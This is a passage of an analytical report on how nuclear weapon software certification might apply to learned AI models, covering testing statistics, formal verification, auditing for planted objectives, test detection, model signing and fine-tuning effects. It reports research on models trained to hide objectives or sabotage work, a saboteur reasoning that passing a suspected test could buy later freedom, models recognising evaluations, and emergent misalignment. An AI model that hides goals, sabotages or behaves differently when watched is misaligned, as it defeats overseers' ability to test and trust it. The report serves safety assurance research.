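If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3, so after n trials without a failure, a team can say at the usual 95 percent confidence level that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a limit of 1 percent takes about 300 trials without a failure, a figure that *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) also gives, and supporting a limit of one in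 a million takes about three million. With one failure, the 3 rises to about 4.7, and the team needs about 4.7 million trials to support the one-in-a-million limit.

Checking three million photographs is feasible. If confirming the right answer took ten seconds per photograph, one person could finish in a little over four working years.

The United States has numerical limits of this kind for its warheads. Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the Defense Department with the Atomic Energy Commission, set them in 1968, and the department's *Nuclear Matters Handbook* reproduces them:

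| Situation | Highest permitted probability | Clean trials needed to show it by testing |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear detonation in normal storage and handling, before the warhead receives its prearm signal | One in a billion over the warhead's lifetime | Three billion warhead lifetimes |
| A nuclear detonation in an abnormal environment, such as a fire or a crash | One in a million per accident | Three million accidents |
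| A yield above four pounds of TNT after the high explosive detonates at any one point | One in a million per event | Three million detonations |

Trials alone have never shown that any of these criteria is met. The United States conducted 1,054 nuclear tests, most of them for other purposes. Even if every one had been a clean test of the last criterion, together they would have supported a limit of only about one in 350.

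Warhead engineers instead rely on designs they can break into parts. A barrier keeps stray electricity away from the detonators, a switch in the barrier closes only for a unique signal, and other components are meant to fail harmlessly in a fire before the barrier does. If two safeguards fail independently, and each fails in at most one accident in 1,000, both will fail in at most one in a million. About 3,000 trials of each without a failure would support that figure, as long as the failures are independent. The recognizer has no such parts because all its weights contribute to every score. The developer could train a second recognizer and require both to agree, but models trained on similar photographs would probably make some of the same mistakes.

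### When the test photographs are the wrong ones

The 3/n calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Photographs from a single flight share the same weather, season, camera and light, so a thousand of them provide far less evidence than a thousand separate flights. *SimVerity* (2026), which concerns agents that succeed in simulation and may fail in the physical world, makes the same point about repeated trials of one deployment. If the team took its three million photographs on 300 flights, and the photographs from each flight tended to succeed or fail together, its evidence would be closer to that from 300 independent trials than from three million.

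Rare conditions are the hardest to sample, and they are often the ones that matter most. The Department of Defense acknowledged in its 1996 manual that it had not extensively tested the combined effects of credible abnormal environments on nuclear weapon systems. Warhead engineers can at least use physics to estimate the combined effect of a fire and an impact, but there is no comparable theory for predicting how the recognizer will respond to a photograph of a snow-covered town through smoke.

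The way people use a model can also change its failure rate. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* studies models that stand in for experiments when designers choose among candidate designs. Two of these models had nearly the same failure rate in an ordinary audit on representative data, 24.7 percent and 25.2 percent, but in deployment one never failed and the other failed every time. Designers choose the candidate with the model's highest score, which tends to select its overestimates, so it matters where the errors fall as well as how many there are. An ordinary audit can also be too harsh: another model in the paper never failed in deployment, although its audited failure rate of 4.8 percent would have led the auditors to reject it.

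The recognizer could have a similar problem. Suppose the bomber takes 100 photographs on its approach and accepts the first one that scores above 0.99. If the chance of a false match is one in 10,000 for each photograph, it could be as high as 1 percent for the mission. An enemy who could repaint roofs or put up decoys would increase the risk by looking for scenes that the recognizer gets wrong. The team would have to test whole missions, including attempts to fool the recognizer, so it could run far fewer trials for the same money.

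### What can a mathematical proof cover?

A proof can cover every input within a range, including those no tester would think to try. The usual method follows a range of inputs through the network and calculates the range of possible outputs.

The small network in the previous section adds the results of two neurons, a − b and b − a, after replacing negative results with zero. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the team wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Each neuron's result lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two ranges shows only that the output is at most 2. The tool can prove the claim by splitting the problem into two cases. If a is at least as large as b, the second neuron gives zero and the output is at most 1. If a is smaller, the first neuron gives zero and the limit is the same.

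Splitting on every neuron in a 300-neuron network could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Modern tools avoid most of this work by calculating tighter ranges and splitting only where necessary.

The collision-avoidance network that Katz and colleagues checked is one of 45 that researchers trained for ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft, to replace a lookup table that used too much memory. Each network has 300 neurons and turns five numbers into scores for five possible turn advisories. The 2017 checks covered ten properties. One was that the network must not advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The competition now gives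 tools 116 seconds for each of the 186 checks.

In the 2026 competition, 13 tools worked on problems, each with a network, a range of inputs, a condition on the output and a time limit. A tool could prove that the condition held, find an input that broke it, or leave the problem unsolved. On the main set of 3,373 problems, the winning tool produced 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, which left about 6 percent unsolved.

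The largest network had 138 million weights, far beyond the few thousand neurons that *Bounding the Black Box* gave as the practical limit for exact proofs. But the tools tried to prove much narrower properties for large networks than for small ones.

| Network | Approximate number of weights | Inputs the property covers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety checks for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state within a bounded range, described by two to six numbers |
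| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Broad ranges of distance, direction and speed |
| Small vision transformers, a type of image model | 68,000 to 76,000 | One photograph, with each colour value changed by at most 1 step out of 255 |
| Indoor object recognizers | 466,000 to 7.4 million | One view, with the camera moved or turned by a tiny amount |
| A large image classifier | 138 million | One photograph, with small changes to between one and all of its 150,528 colour values |

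The indoor recognizers are the closest to the bomber's. Ladner and colleagues give a hundredth of a millimetre as their example of camera movement. A proof that the recognizer gives the same answer after such a small movement would be correct, but we could conclude very little from it about a bomber travelling at hundreds of metres per second.

Developers can train networks so that their behaviour is easier to prove, but this makes the networks less accurate. One of the competition's networks sorts small photographs into ten categories and gets 83.5 percent of them right. It is provably correct on 66.0 percent when each colour value may shift by up to 2 steps out of 255. A similar network, trained to withstand shifts of 8 steps, gets 57.2 percent right and is provably correct on 35.5 percent.

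The competition also has a problem set about language. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network of about 4,000 weights sorts the lists into two classes, for example by whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The tools had to prove that the small network correctly classified every point in a region around a sentence and its rewordings. Such a proof applies to the small network but not to the language model that produced the numbers.

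The proving tools make mistakes too. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the worst tool gave 955, which its developer attributed partly to a late bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. The runner-up gave none, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. There may be more errors than were published, because the organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance and a false proof is discovered only if somebody finds a counterexample.

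Rounding is another problem. Many of the tools treat numbers as exact, but a real processor rounds its results, so a condition that only just holds in the proof might fail on the aircraft.

A nuclear verification team could deal with some of this by using several tools from different developers, much as it already obtains its own compiler. The organizers also hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that another program can check. The checking program can be much simpler than the tool that finds the proof, perhaps simple enough for the team to read line by line. Neither measure would help the team state what it wanted to prove about the bomber's recognizer.

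### Searching a model for planted behaviour

Cross-check analysis looks for sabotage, and AI researchers have begun to run experiments that closely resemble it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported an early one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They planted an objective in a language model by training it to write whatever would score well with the automated graders that developers use in training, even when this made its answers worse. They also trained it not to admit to this objective.

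Four teams that did not know the objective then had three days to find it. Three of them had the model's weights and its training data, and all three succeeded. They questioned the model, searched the training data, and used tools that examine the numbers inside a model as it runs. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. One model and four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, but the experiment supports the Air Force's view that a team looking for sabotage needs more than the finished product.

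Anthropic later automated some of this work. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three AI agents that investigate other models. In a test, they uncovered a planted goal, and Anthropic began using them in its audits of new models.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how often such searches succeed. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A search counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

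With only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of its attempts. With the best tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts, it succeeded in 58.0 percent. Tools that examined the model's internals did less well than the best questioning tools, and one of them reduced the success rate to 22.3 percent. The agent sometimes ignored or misread good evidence that a tool had produced. The results also varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the models. With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on half of the models, but the tool helped little on the hardest ones.

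These figures probably understate what a skilled human team could achieve with more time, a stronger agent and access to the training data. But they may also be too high, because the agent knew there was a planted behaviour to find and had ten guesses at it. Since all 56 models had a planted behaviour, the experiment also couldn't show how often the agent would report one in a clean model.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two versions without this training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations for each model. A researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours to study the results, and classified all five correctly.

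The agent's summaries and average scores clearly exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations with the other two, but averaging thousands of results hid that evidence. The human auditor found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. A safety office that received only a summary could miss such evidence too, which is a good reason for the Air Force's rule that the verification team report the result of each procedure.

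The experiment was an easy case in some ways, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide and the sabotage spread to work unrelated to the company. The auditor also worked for the developer and plays a similar role in its real audits, so the arrangement would fail the Air Force's test of independence. Outside review does happen. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the risk assessment in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

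False alarms may be an even bigger problem than missed sabotage. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors read records of AI research and flagged 30 of the 55 that contained deliberate sabotage, but also 17 of the 49 clean ones. The auditors were told to assume that half of the records were sabotaged, and real sabotage should be much rarer. If 100 out of 10,000 records were sabotaged and the auditors flagged records at the same rates, they would flag about 55 sabotaged records and more than 3,400 clean ones, so fewer than 2 percent of their alarms would be real.

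People who expected little sabotage would presumably be less suspicious and miss more of it. The Air Force's rule on reporting suspected sabotage works when suspicious lines of code are rare and an investigator can find out what each one does. It would work less well if a third of honest models looked suspicious and nobody could clear them.

### Checking how the developer trained the model

Aviation regulators have concentrated on the process that produces a model. Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* reported on a joint study by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss start-up, which defined a framework called learning assurance. EASA later expanded on this in guidance for developers, the second issue of which appeared in March 2024. For the recognizer, its main steps would look roughly like this:

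1. The developer defines the conditions in which the recognizer will work, such as the altitudes, seasons, light levels and cameras.
2. It shows that its photographs cover those conditions and that their labels are correct.
3. It plans and records the training, and keeps the final test photographs out of it.
4. It tests the trained model against its requirements, and tests it again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer.
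5. Someone independent checks the work on the data and the training.

This would fill part of the gap in the nuclear manual. It could catch many honest mistakes, such as a set of photographs with no snow in it. The requirement to define the operating conditions would also help the testers, who need to know what a representative photograph is.

EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, responds to the European Union's AI Act and sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers AI systems that learn from data, including by supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in unlabelled data. It allows two levels of use, in which the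 AI either assists a person or works together with one.

The recognizer learns from labelled photographs, so it is the right type of model, but its use fits less well. It confirms the target without anyone checking its answer, which looks more like the "advanced automation" that EASA calls Level 3. EASA discusses Level 3 in a draft third issue of its guidance, along with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning to finish training large language models, so those models would not fit neatly into the proposed rules either.

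EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In the summary of a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) listed the 2025 proposal and the draft guidance, but not the second proposal.

Learning assurance provides evidence that a developer worked carefully, which is weaker than evidence of what the finished model does. A developer could follow every step and still produce a recognizer that fails on some unusual scene. It is also better suited to accidents than to sabotage, because a saboteur on the developer's staff could fill in the records correctly. Finally, it requires listing the conditions of use, which is possible for a recognizer but very difficult for a general-purpose chatbot.

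### Do secret tests work on a model that can recognize them?

Keeping tests secret from the developer, as the Air Force does, would also help with a learned model, since a developer who knew the test photographs could train on them. But some models can detect that they are being tested, even when they haven't seen the test before.

Researchers measure how well a model can tell tests from real use by showing it records of both kinds of conversation and asking which is which. They report the result as AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. In 2025, Needham and colleagues reported scores of up to 0.83 overall, and up to 0.95 when the records showed a model carrying out tasks with tools.

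*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 newer records. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three leading American developers did best in its family. Google's score rose from 0.76 to 0.87 in one generation. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at detecting tests, and that the improvement followed a regular curve.

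These studies asked the models directly, so they don't show how often a model considers the question on its own, or whether it behaves differently as a result. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble a developer's traffic.

There is other evidence that models consider, unprompted, whether they are being tested. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of one set of runs. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks by a later model, Sonnet 4.5, rose from 20 percent to 80 percent during training. In the sabotage audit described above, one saboteur received an unauthorized order to release another model. It refused, after reasoning in writing that the order might be a test and that refusing might earn it more freedom for real sabotage later.

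Suppose a model recognizes 80 percent of tests and mistakes 20 percent of real uses for tests, which is roughly what a score of 0.89 would allow. If it misbehaved only when it thought the use was real, it would misbehave in 20 percent of tests and 80 percent of real uses. A verification team would notice the problem but underestimate its frequency by a factor of four. If the model recognized every test, three million clean trials would reveal nothing about how it behaved in real use.

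Somebody who plants a behaviour in a model can also make it escape the tests that auditors are known to use.

Even without a saboteur, a language model can learn what tests look like from its ordinary training.

A narrow model is easier to test secretly. The recognizer receives only a photograph. If the team uses real photographs from the right camera, a test can look identical to the mission. A language model working as an agent reads long instructions, files and messages, any of which might reveal the test. Testers can start from records of real use, but this doesn't remove every clue. Li and colleagues found that models judged conversations differently depending on which model had written the replies, even after the researchers replaced the last nine messages.

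*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that signals inside all six models it examined could separate test prompts from real ones, with scores above 0.7. Other researchers have strengthened or suppressed such signals and seen the models' safety-related behaviour change. A verification team with access to the weights could therefore also try suppressing the signal, repeating its tests and comparing the results. However, it would be testing a slightly altered model, and would have to show that the alteration had changed nothing else that mattered.

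## When is an updated model still the certified model?

A verification team's trials, proofs and audits all concern one version of a model. If the developer changes the weights, or an operator runs them with different settings, someone has to decide how much of that evidence still applies. The nuclear regime starts with proof that the fielded file is the approved file, and this is the part that transfers most easily to learned models.

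### Proving that the file has not changed

A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A cryptographic hash function reduces a file of any size to a short number, 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. Changing even one of the model's 1.12 trillion bits will almost certainly produce a completely different hash. A computer that reads a gigabyte per second can check the whole model in less than two and a half minutes. An ordinary checksum also detects accidental damage, but an attacker can often alter a file without changing its checksum. Nobody has found a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

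The user also needs to know which hash is correct. A developer can identify it with a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check. Google (2025) argues that models particularly need signatures because they are "an uninspectable collection of weights", so users could not tell from looking at a model that an attacker had tampered with it.

OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source software security, publishes a signing format for models. The developer lists every file in the package, including the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model reads. One signature covers the whole list, which includes a hash of each file. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a free tool for signing and checking models. NVIDIA signs model versions in the OpenSSF format, and IBM has released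 signatures for its Granite models, with instructions for confirming that IBM's account signed them.

Checking a model file's signature is a stronger check than the Air Force's annual survey of identifying numbers. But a valid signature shows only who vouched for the file. A developer unaware that its training data contained a hidden trigger would still sign the resulting model.

Someone who uses a model on another company's servers has no file to check. An Internet-Draft by Sharif, which is an individual's proposal and not an adopted standard, lists the danger that a provider might quietly substitute a less capable model. Hardware attestation addresses this by having the server's processor report what it is running:

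1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the processor.
2. When the server starts, the processor computes a hash of the software that it loads.
3. That software computes the hash of the weights and stops if it is not the approved one.
4. The user sends a random number. The processor signs the number together with the hash of its software, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
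5. The user checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hash with the approved one.

Since 2024, Apple has used checks much like the Air Force's start-up checks on servers that run its larger AI models. The difference is that a remote user can see the result of Apple's checks. An iPhone sends its request only to a server that can attest to running software that Apple has publicly logged.

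Attestation depends on the key staying secret. In 2025, researchers put inexpensive equipment between a server's processor and its memory and extracted keys that would let them forge reports. An operator with physical control of the machine could therefore still cheat, although this takes more skill than swapping a file.

### What the hash leaves out

Two organizations can run identical weights and get different behaviour, because the weights only partly determine a model's answers. The answers also depend, for example, on the system prompt, which is text the operator places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave.

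At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Grok began making claims about violence against white people in South Africa. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said the change was unauthorized and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February.

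xAI already had a review process for changes to Grok's prompt. Neowin (2025) reported that, by xAI's account, somebody had circumvented it, and that the company did not say who. In response, xAI published Grok's prompts and promised new controls to stop employees from editing them without review.

Since xAI attributed the incident to the prompt alone, a hash of the weights would presumably have stayed the same throughout. A signed list that included the prompt would have prevented the incident only if Grok's servers had refused to run any prompt not on the list. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders notice a bad change, but only once it is in use. The US Air Force's definition of software includes configuration files, so it would probably cover a system prompt.

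Many models also use tools, such as search engines and databases. The Model Context Protocol is a standard through which models find and use outside tools. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) compares it to dynamic linking, in which a program loads some of its code from separate files only when it runs. The owner of a tool can therefore change what the model receives without touching the operator's files. An operator could record the tool's name and version in the signed list, but usually cannot hash software on someone else's server.

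Retrieved documents change even more often, and freezing them would defeat the purpose of retrieving them. A certifying office would do better to treat them as inputs, like the recognizer's photographs, and have the verification team test the model with outdated, false and hostile documents.

Operators also often quantize a model, which means rounding its weights to fewer bits to save memory. At four bits per weight, the 140-gigabyte model shrinks to 35 gigabytes. The result is a different file and may behave differently, though people commonly refer to it as the same model.

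An attacker can exploit the rounding by preparing weights that behave well at full precision and badly once rounded. Sharif's draft cites 2025 research in which an attack on quantized models that passed the standard security checks succeeded 88.7 percent of the time. The draft proposes that developers sign the quantized weights as well as the originals. The verification team would also have to test the rounded version, for the same reason that the Air Force will not accept tests of a prototype.

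### Getting the same answer twice

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even when its weights and number format are fixed. Operators often have a model choose its words partly at random, but they can turn this off so that it always picks the most likely word. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a model the same question 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers.

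An unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits of each result and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor splits long sums into blocks, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the way it splits them depends on how many requests it is processing together. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The differences are tiny, but when two words are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and that word affects the rest of the answer.

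Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the number of simultaneous requests no longer affected the result, and all 1,000 answers were identical. Hatta puts the slowdown at about 61.5 percent for this first version and about 34 percent for a later one by the team behind SGLang, a program for running models. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes to reduce the computing overhead by having the server guarantee repeatable answers only for the requests that need them, since many users neither need nor benefit from exact repetition.

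These methods work on one type of chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that the rewritten calculations still depend on the chip's design. It also describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues ran models in 12 combinations of hardware and settings, with randomness turned off. Accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9 percent, though the set has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers would produce a gap of that size. Reasoning models' answers to essentially every problem diverged within about the first 100 tokens, or pieces of words. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) considers a related problem, in which two programs each give repeatable answers but one program's answers differ from the other's.

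A certified model's outputs need to be repeatable mainly so that a verification team can reproduce a failure. If it can't, the developer can't investigate the failure and might dismiss it as a fluke. A military operator can avoid much of the variation between runs by running the model on a dedicated machine that handles one request at a time, as it would run the bomber's recognizer anyway. The operator would then have to treat a new chip or a new version of the inference software, the program that runs the model, as the Air Force treats a new compiler.

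### Can anyone rebuild the weights?

For a model, the equivalent of rebuilding software from source code would be repeating the training and getting the same weights. According to Hatta, the team would have to reproduce the training program, the data, the settings, the sequence of random numbers, the software tools and the hardware.

Exact retraining is possible for some models. Hatta reports that Chen and colleagues reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model exactly in 2022 by recording and replaying the random choices made during training and replacing operations that gave varying results. According to Hatta, the developers of PyTorch, a popular program for training models, consider training repeatable on one platform and one release, but offer no general guarantee across chip designs or versions. A verification team could probably retrain a million-weight recognizer exactly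 if the developer planned for this from the beginning.

Hatta accepts that requiring full reproduction of a trillion-weight model is unrealistic at 2026 prices, and suggests that outsiders repeat only parts of the training. The developer would save the weights at regular intervals, and the verification team would pick some intervals at random and repeat the training between one saved copy and the next.

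Repeating part of the training would detect widespread cheating much better than a single act of sabotage. Suppose the developer divides the training into 1,000 intervals and the team repeats ten of them. The team would have a 97 percent chance of repeating at least one tampered interval if somebody had tampered with 300, but only a 1 percent chance if somebody had tampered with one.

Even an exact rebuild would not expose a trigger that a saboteur had hidden in the training photographs, because the rebuilt model would contain the same trigger.

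### A small change with broad effects

When a developer changes nuclear weapon-system software, the US Air Force wants the amount of retesting to depend on the traceable links to the changed sections. Fine-tuning experiments suggest that developers can't limit the retesting of a learned model in this way.

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security hole that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. They then asked the model about things unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly. On eight selected questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, which here means malicious or harmful. For example, it recommended violence and argued that AI should rule over people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Researchers call this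 effect emergent misalignment.

Betley's team also trained models on secure code, and on the same insecure code with requests explaining that it was for teaching. Neither set of models showed the broad effect in the original tests. The content of the code alone therefore could not explain the effect, and the researchers suspected that the apparent intention behind the code had influenced the model.

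Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI soon reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. They generated 6,000 questions in each area, used a language model to write correct and incorrect answers, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set. Every set of incorrect answers made the model broadly misaligned, but the correct sets did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money rob a bank. The team saw the effect again when it used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers.

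The change to the weights can be very small. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding a minimal adjustment to one of a model's many tables of weights. Developers often store such an adjustment, called an adapter, in a separate file. The original weights file is then unchanged and still has the certified hash, even though the model now behaves differently.

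### How reliable is the effect?

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 narrow datasets, producing 104 altered models. They tested each on up to 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and left out items from the same subject area as the training data. Their score is the increase in a model's rate of misbehaviour divided by the largest increase possible. A model that misbehaved 20 percent of the time before fine-tuning and 60 percent afterwards would score 0.5, because its rate rose by 40 of a possible 80 percentage points.

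Average scores for the eight models ranged from 0.565 to 0.001, with no clear relationship to size. The worst model had also lost some general ability, so its score may partly reflect incompetence. The best model may have been less affected because the fine-tuning method reached only part of its unusual design. The researchers trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

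In this study, insecure code, the original cause, produced no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions when averaged over the eight models, although it did increase discrimination on the larger set of items. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts more doubt on the whole phenomenon. It reproduced the misalignment but found that it depended heavily on seemingly minor features of the training data, and suggests that some of it may come from quirks of the data and the tests.

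These results weaken the claim that narrow fine-tuning generally makes models malicious. They are less reassuring to a certifying office, which has to decide whether a particular update is safe. If minor features of the data determine whether a model's behaviour changes broadly, the office can't tell from a description of the update whether it will cause such a change.

### What a retest can miss

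A developer could respond by rerunning all the tests after every update, instead of tracing the change to choose some of them. This would take less work than the first round, because the team could reuse its confirmed answers for the photographs and look closely only at those on which the old and new recognizers disagree. The team would need to replace some of the photographs regularly, since a developer who saw the results for successive releases would gradually learn what the tests contained.

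The old tests may still miss the new behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two OpenAI models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When 20 percent of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers asked it to answer the same questions as a piece of Python text, 22.3 percent of its answers were misaligned. For GPT-4.1, the figure was 31.2 percent.

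The cue need not involve code. The same researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and never when the user was bored on a road trip. GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version of the insecure code, which had seemed harmless in Betley's tests, gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when the questions mentioned a class.

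Further training repairs much of the damage. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment in a model by fine-tuning it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations. It then passed the standard tests, but with the Python formatting, 0.41 percent of its answers were still misaligned. Despite the large improvement, a verification team with a limit of one in a million would have to reject the model.

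These findings suggest how a team might adapt the Air Force's idea of testing around a change. The team would need the new training data so that it could write extra tests resembling the data in subject, wording and format. It would run these along with all the old tests, because the original experiments also found misbehaviour far from the training data.

The team could also compare the model's internal signals before and after the update. Wang and colleagues found that a signal associated with toxic characters grew stronger when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, although their behavioural tests detected nothing at that level. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a related group of signals during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. The team could use such signals as an early warning, but a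 clean result would be little evidence against misbehaviour that has no known signal.

### Approving updates in advance

Full recertification after every update would be slow. For medical devices that use AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can instead review planned updates before the company makes them. The company submits a predetermined change control plan along with its device. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for this in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on AI-enabled devices two years later.

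A plan has three parts:

- a description of the specific changes that the company intends to make;
- a protocol for making them, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way updates will reach users;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the company will control the risks.

If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can release updates that follow it without a new application each time. The company should not release an update that fails its tests. The device must keep its intended use, and changes outside the plan fall under the agency's ordinary rules, which often require a new application.

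In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA gave the example of software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the software to reduce false alarms without missing more real emergencies, and it could release that update under its plan. But if the retrained software could also predict instability 15 minutes in advance, the manufacturer could not advertise this under the same plan, because it would be a new use.

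Under its rules on continuous delivery, the Air Force also approves a procedure for making changes, but only for software outside the nuclear critical part, while the FDA allows a company to change the model that makes the medical judgment. Full recertification would require an independent team to examine each new version of the recognizer. Under an FDA-style plan, the Safety Center would approve the limits and the tests once, and the developer would apply them to each new version.

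Suppose the recognizer's plan allowed the developer to add photographs of snow, while keeping the same camera, kind of target and score of 0.99 for a match. Each new version would have to pass on three million photographs that the developer had never seen, with no loss of accuracy in any season. A new camera would need full certification.

The FDA's arrangement relies on the company to run its own tests honestly, which would not satisfy the Air Force's rules on independence and sabotage. A nuclear version could keep the advance approval but have the verification team run the tests. The plan should also limit the total change across updates. If each update could raise the rate of false matches by 10 percent, ten updates could multiply it by about 2.6, so the team would need to compare every version with the one it originally certified.

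Advance approval suits models with few possible outputs. An intensive-care monitor can sound an alarm at the wrong time or fail to sound one, and its tests can count both mistakes. A chatbot retrained to write better code might also give different medical advice, and the retraining plan would probably include no test for that.

For a model with a safety-critical job, this evidence supports roughly the following rechecks. A less dangerous use would justify lighter ones.

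| Change | Does the original weights file keep its hash? | Recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the certified package to an identical machine | Yes | Check the signature and every hash, with no new tests |
| Editing the system prompt or the score needed for a match | Yes | Independent review of the edit, then all the behavioural tests |
| Adding or updating a tool | Yes | Tests of the model with that tool, including wrong and hostile results from it |
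| Refreshing retrieved documents | Yes | Automatic regression tests, if the team has already tested the model with false and hostile documents |
| New chip or inference software | Yes | Comparison with the certified system's recorded outputs, and all the behavioural tests if any differ |
| Rounding the weights to fewer bits | No | All the tests on the rounded version, including the search for planted behaviour |
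| Attaching an adapter | Yes | The same as for fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning | No | All the tests and the search for planted behaviour, plus new tests that resemble the training data |
| Retraining a narrow model within an approved plan | No | The plan's tests, run by the verification team, and a comparison with the first certified version |
| Retraining for a new use, or training a new model | No | Full certification |

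## Can a model be kept outside the part that needs certifying?

The US Air Force lets uncertified software run in a nuclear weapon system as long as it cannot affect a Critical Signal. A program office could therefore try to put a learned model in the uncertified part of the system, where the requirements it would otherwise fail do not apply. This can keep the model from affecting the weapon directly, but the model could still influence the people who decide what to tell the weapon to do.

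### What a model can do behind a partition

Suppose a bomber carries a model that predicts which of the weapon system's parts will fail soon. The model needs status reports from the nuclear critical software and sends nothing back. Under the conditions for continuous delivery described earlier, the critical software would have its own processor or protected memory, send its reports over a one-way connection, and encrypt any signal that had to pass through the model's side.

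The model could then crash, produce nonsense or contain a hidden trigger without changing a Critical Signal, because its output would have no route to the critical software. The verification team would have to show that no such route exists, but would not have to understand the model's weights. Engineers know how to check this by examining the wiring, memory and encryption keys.

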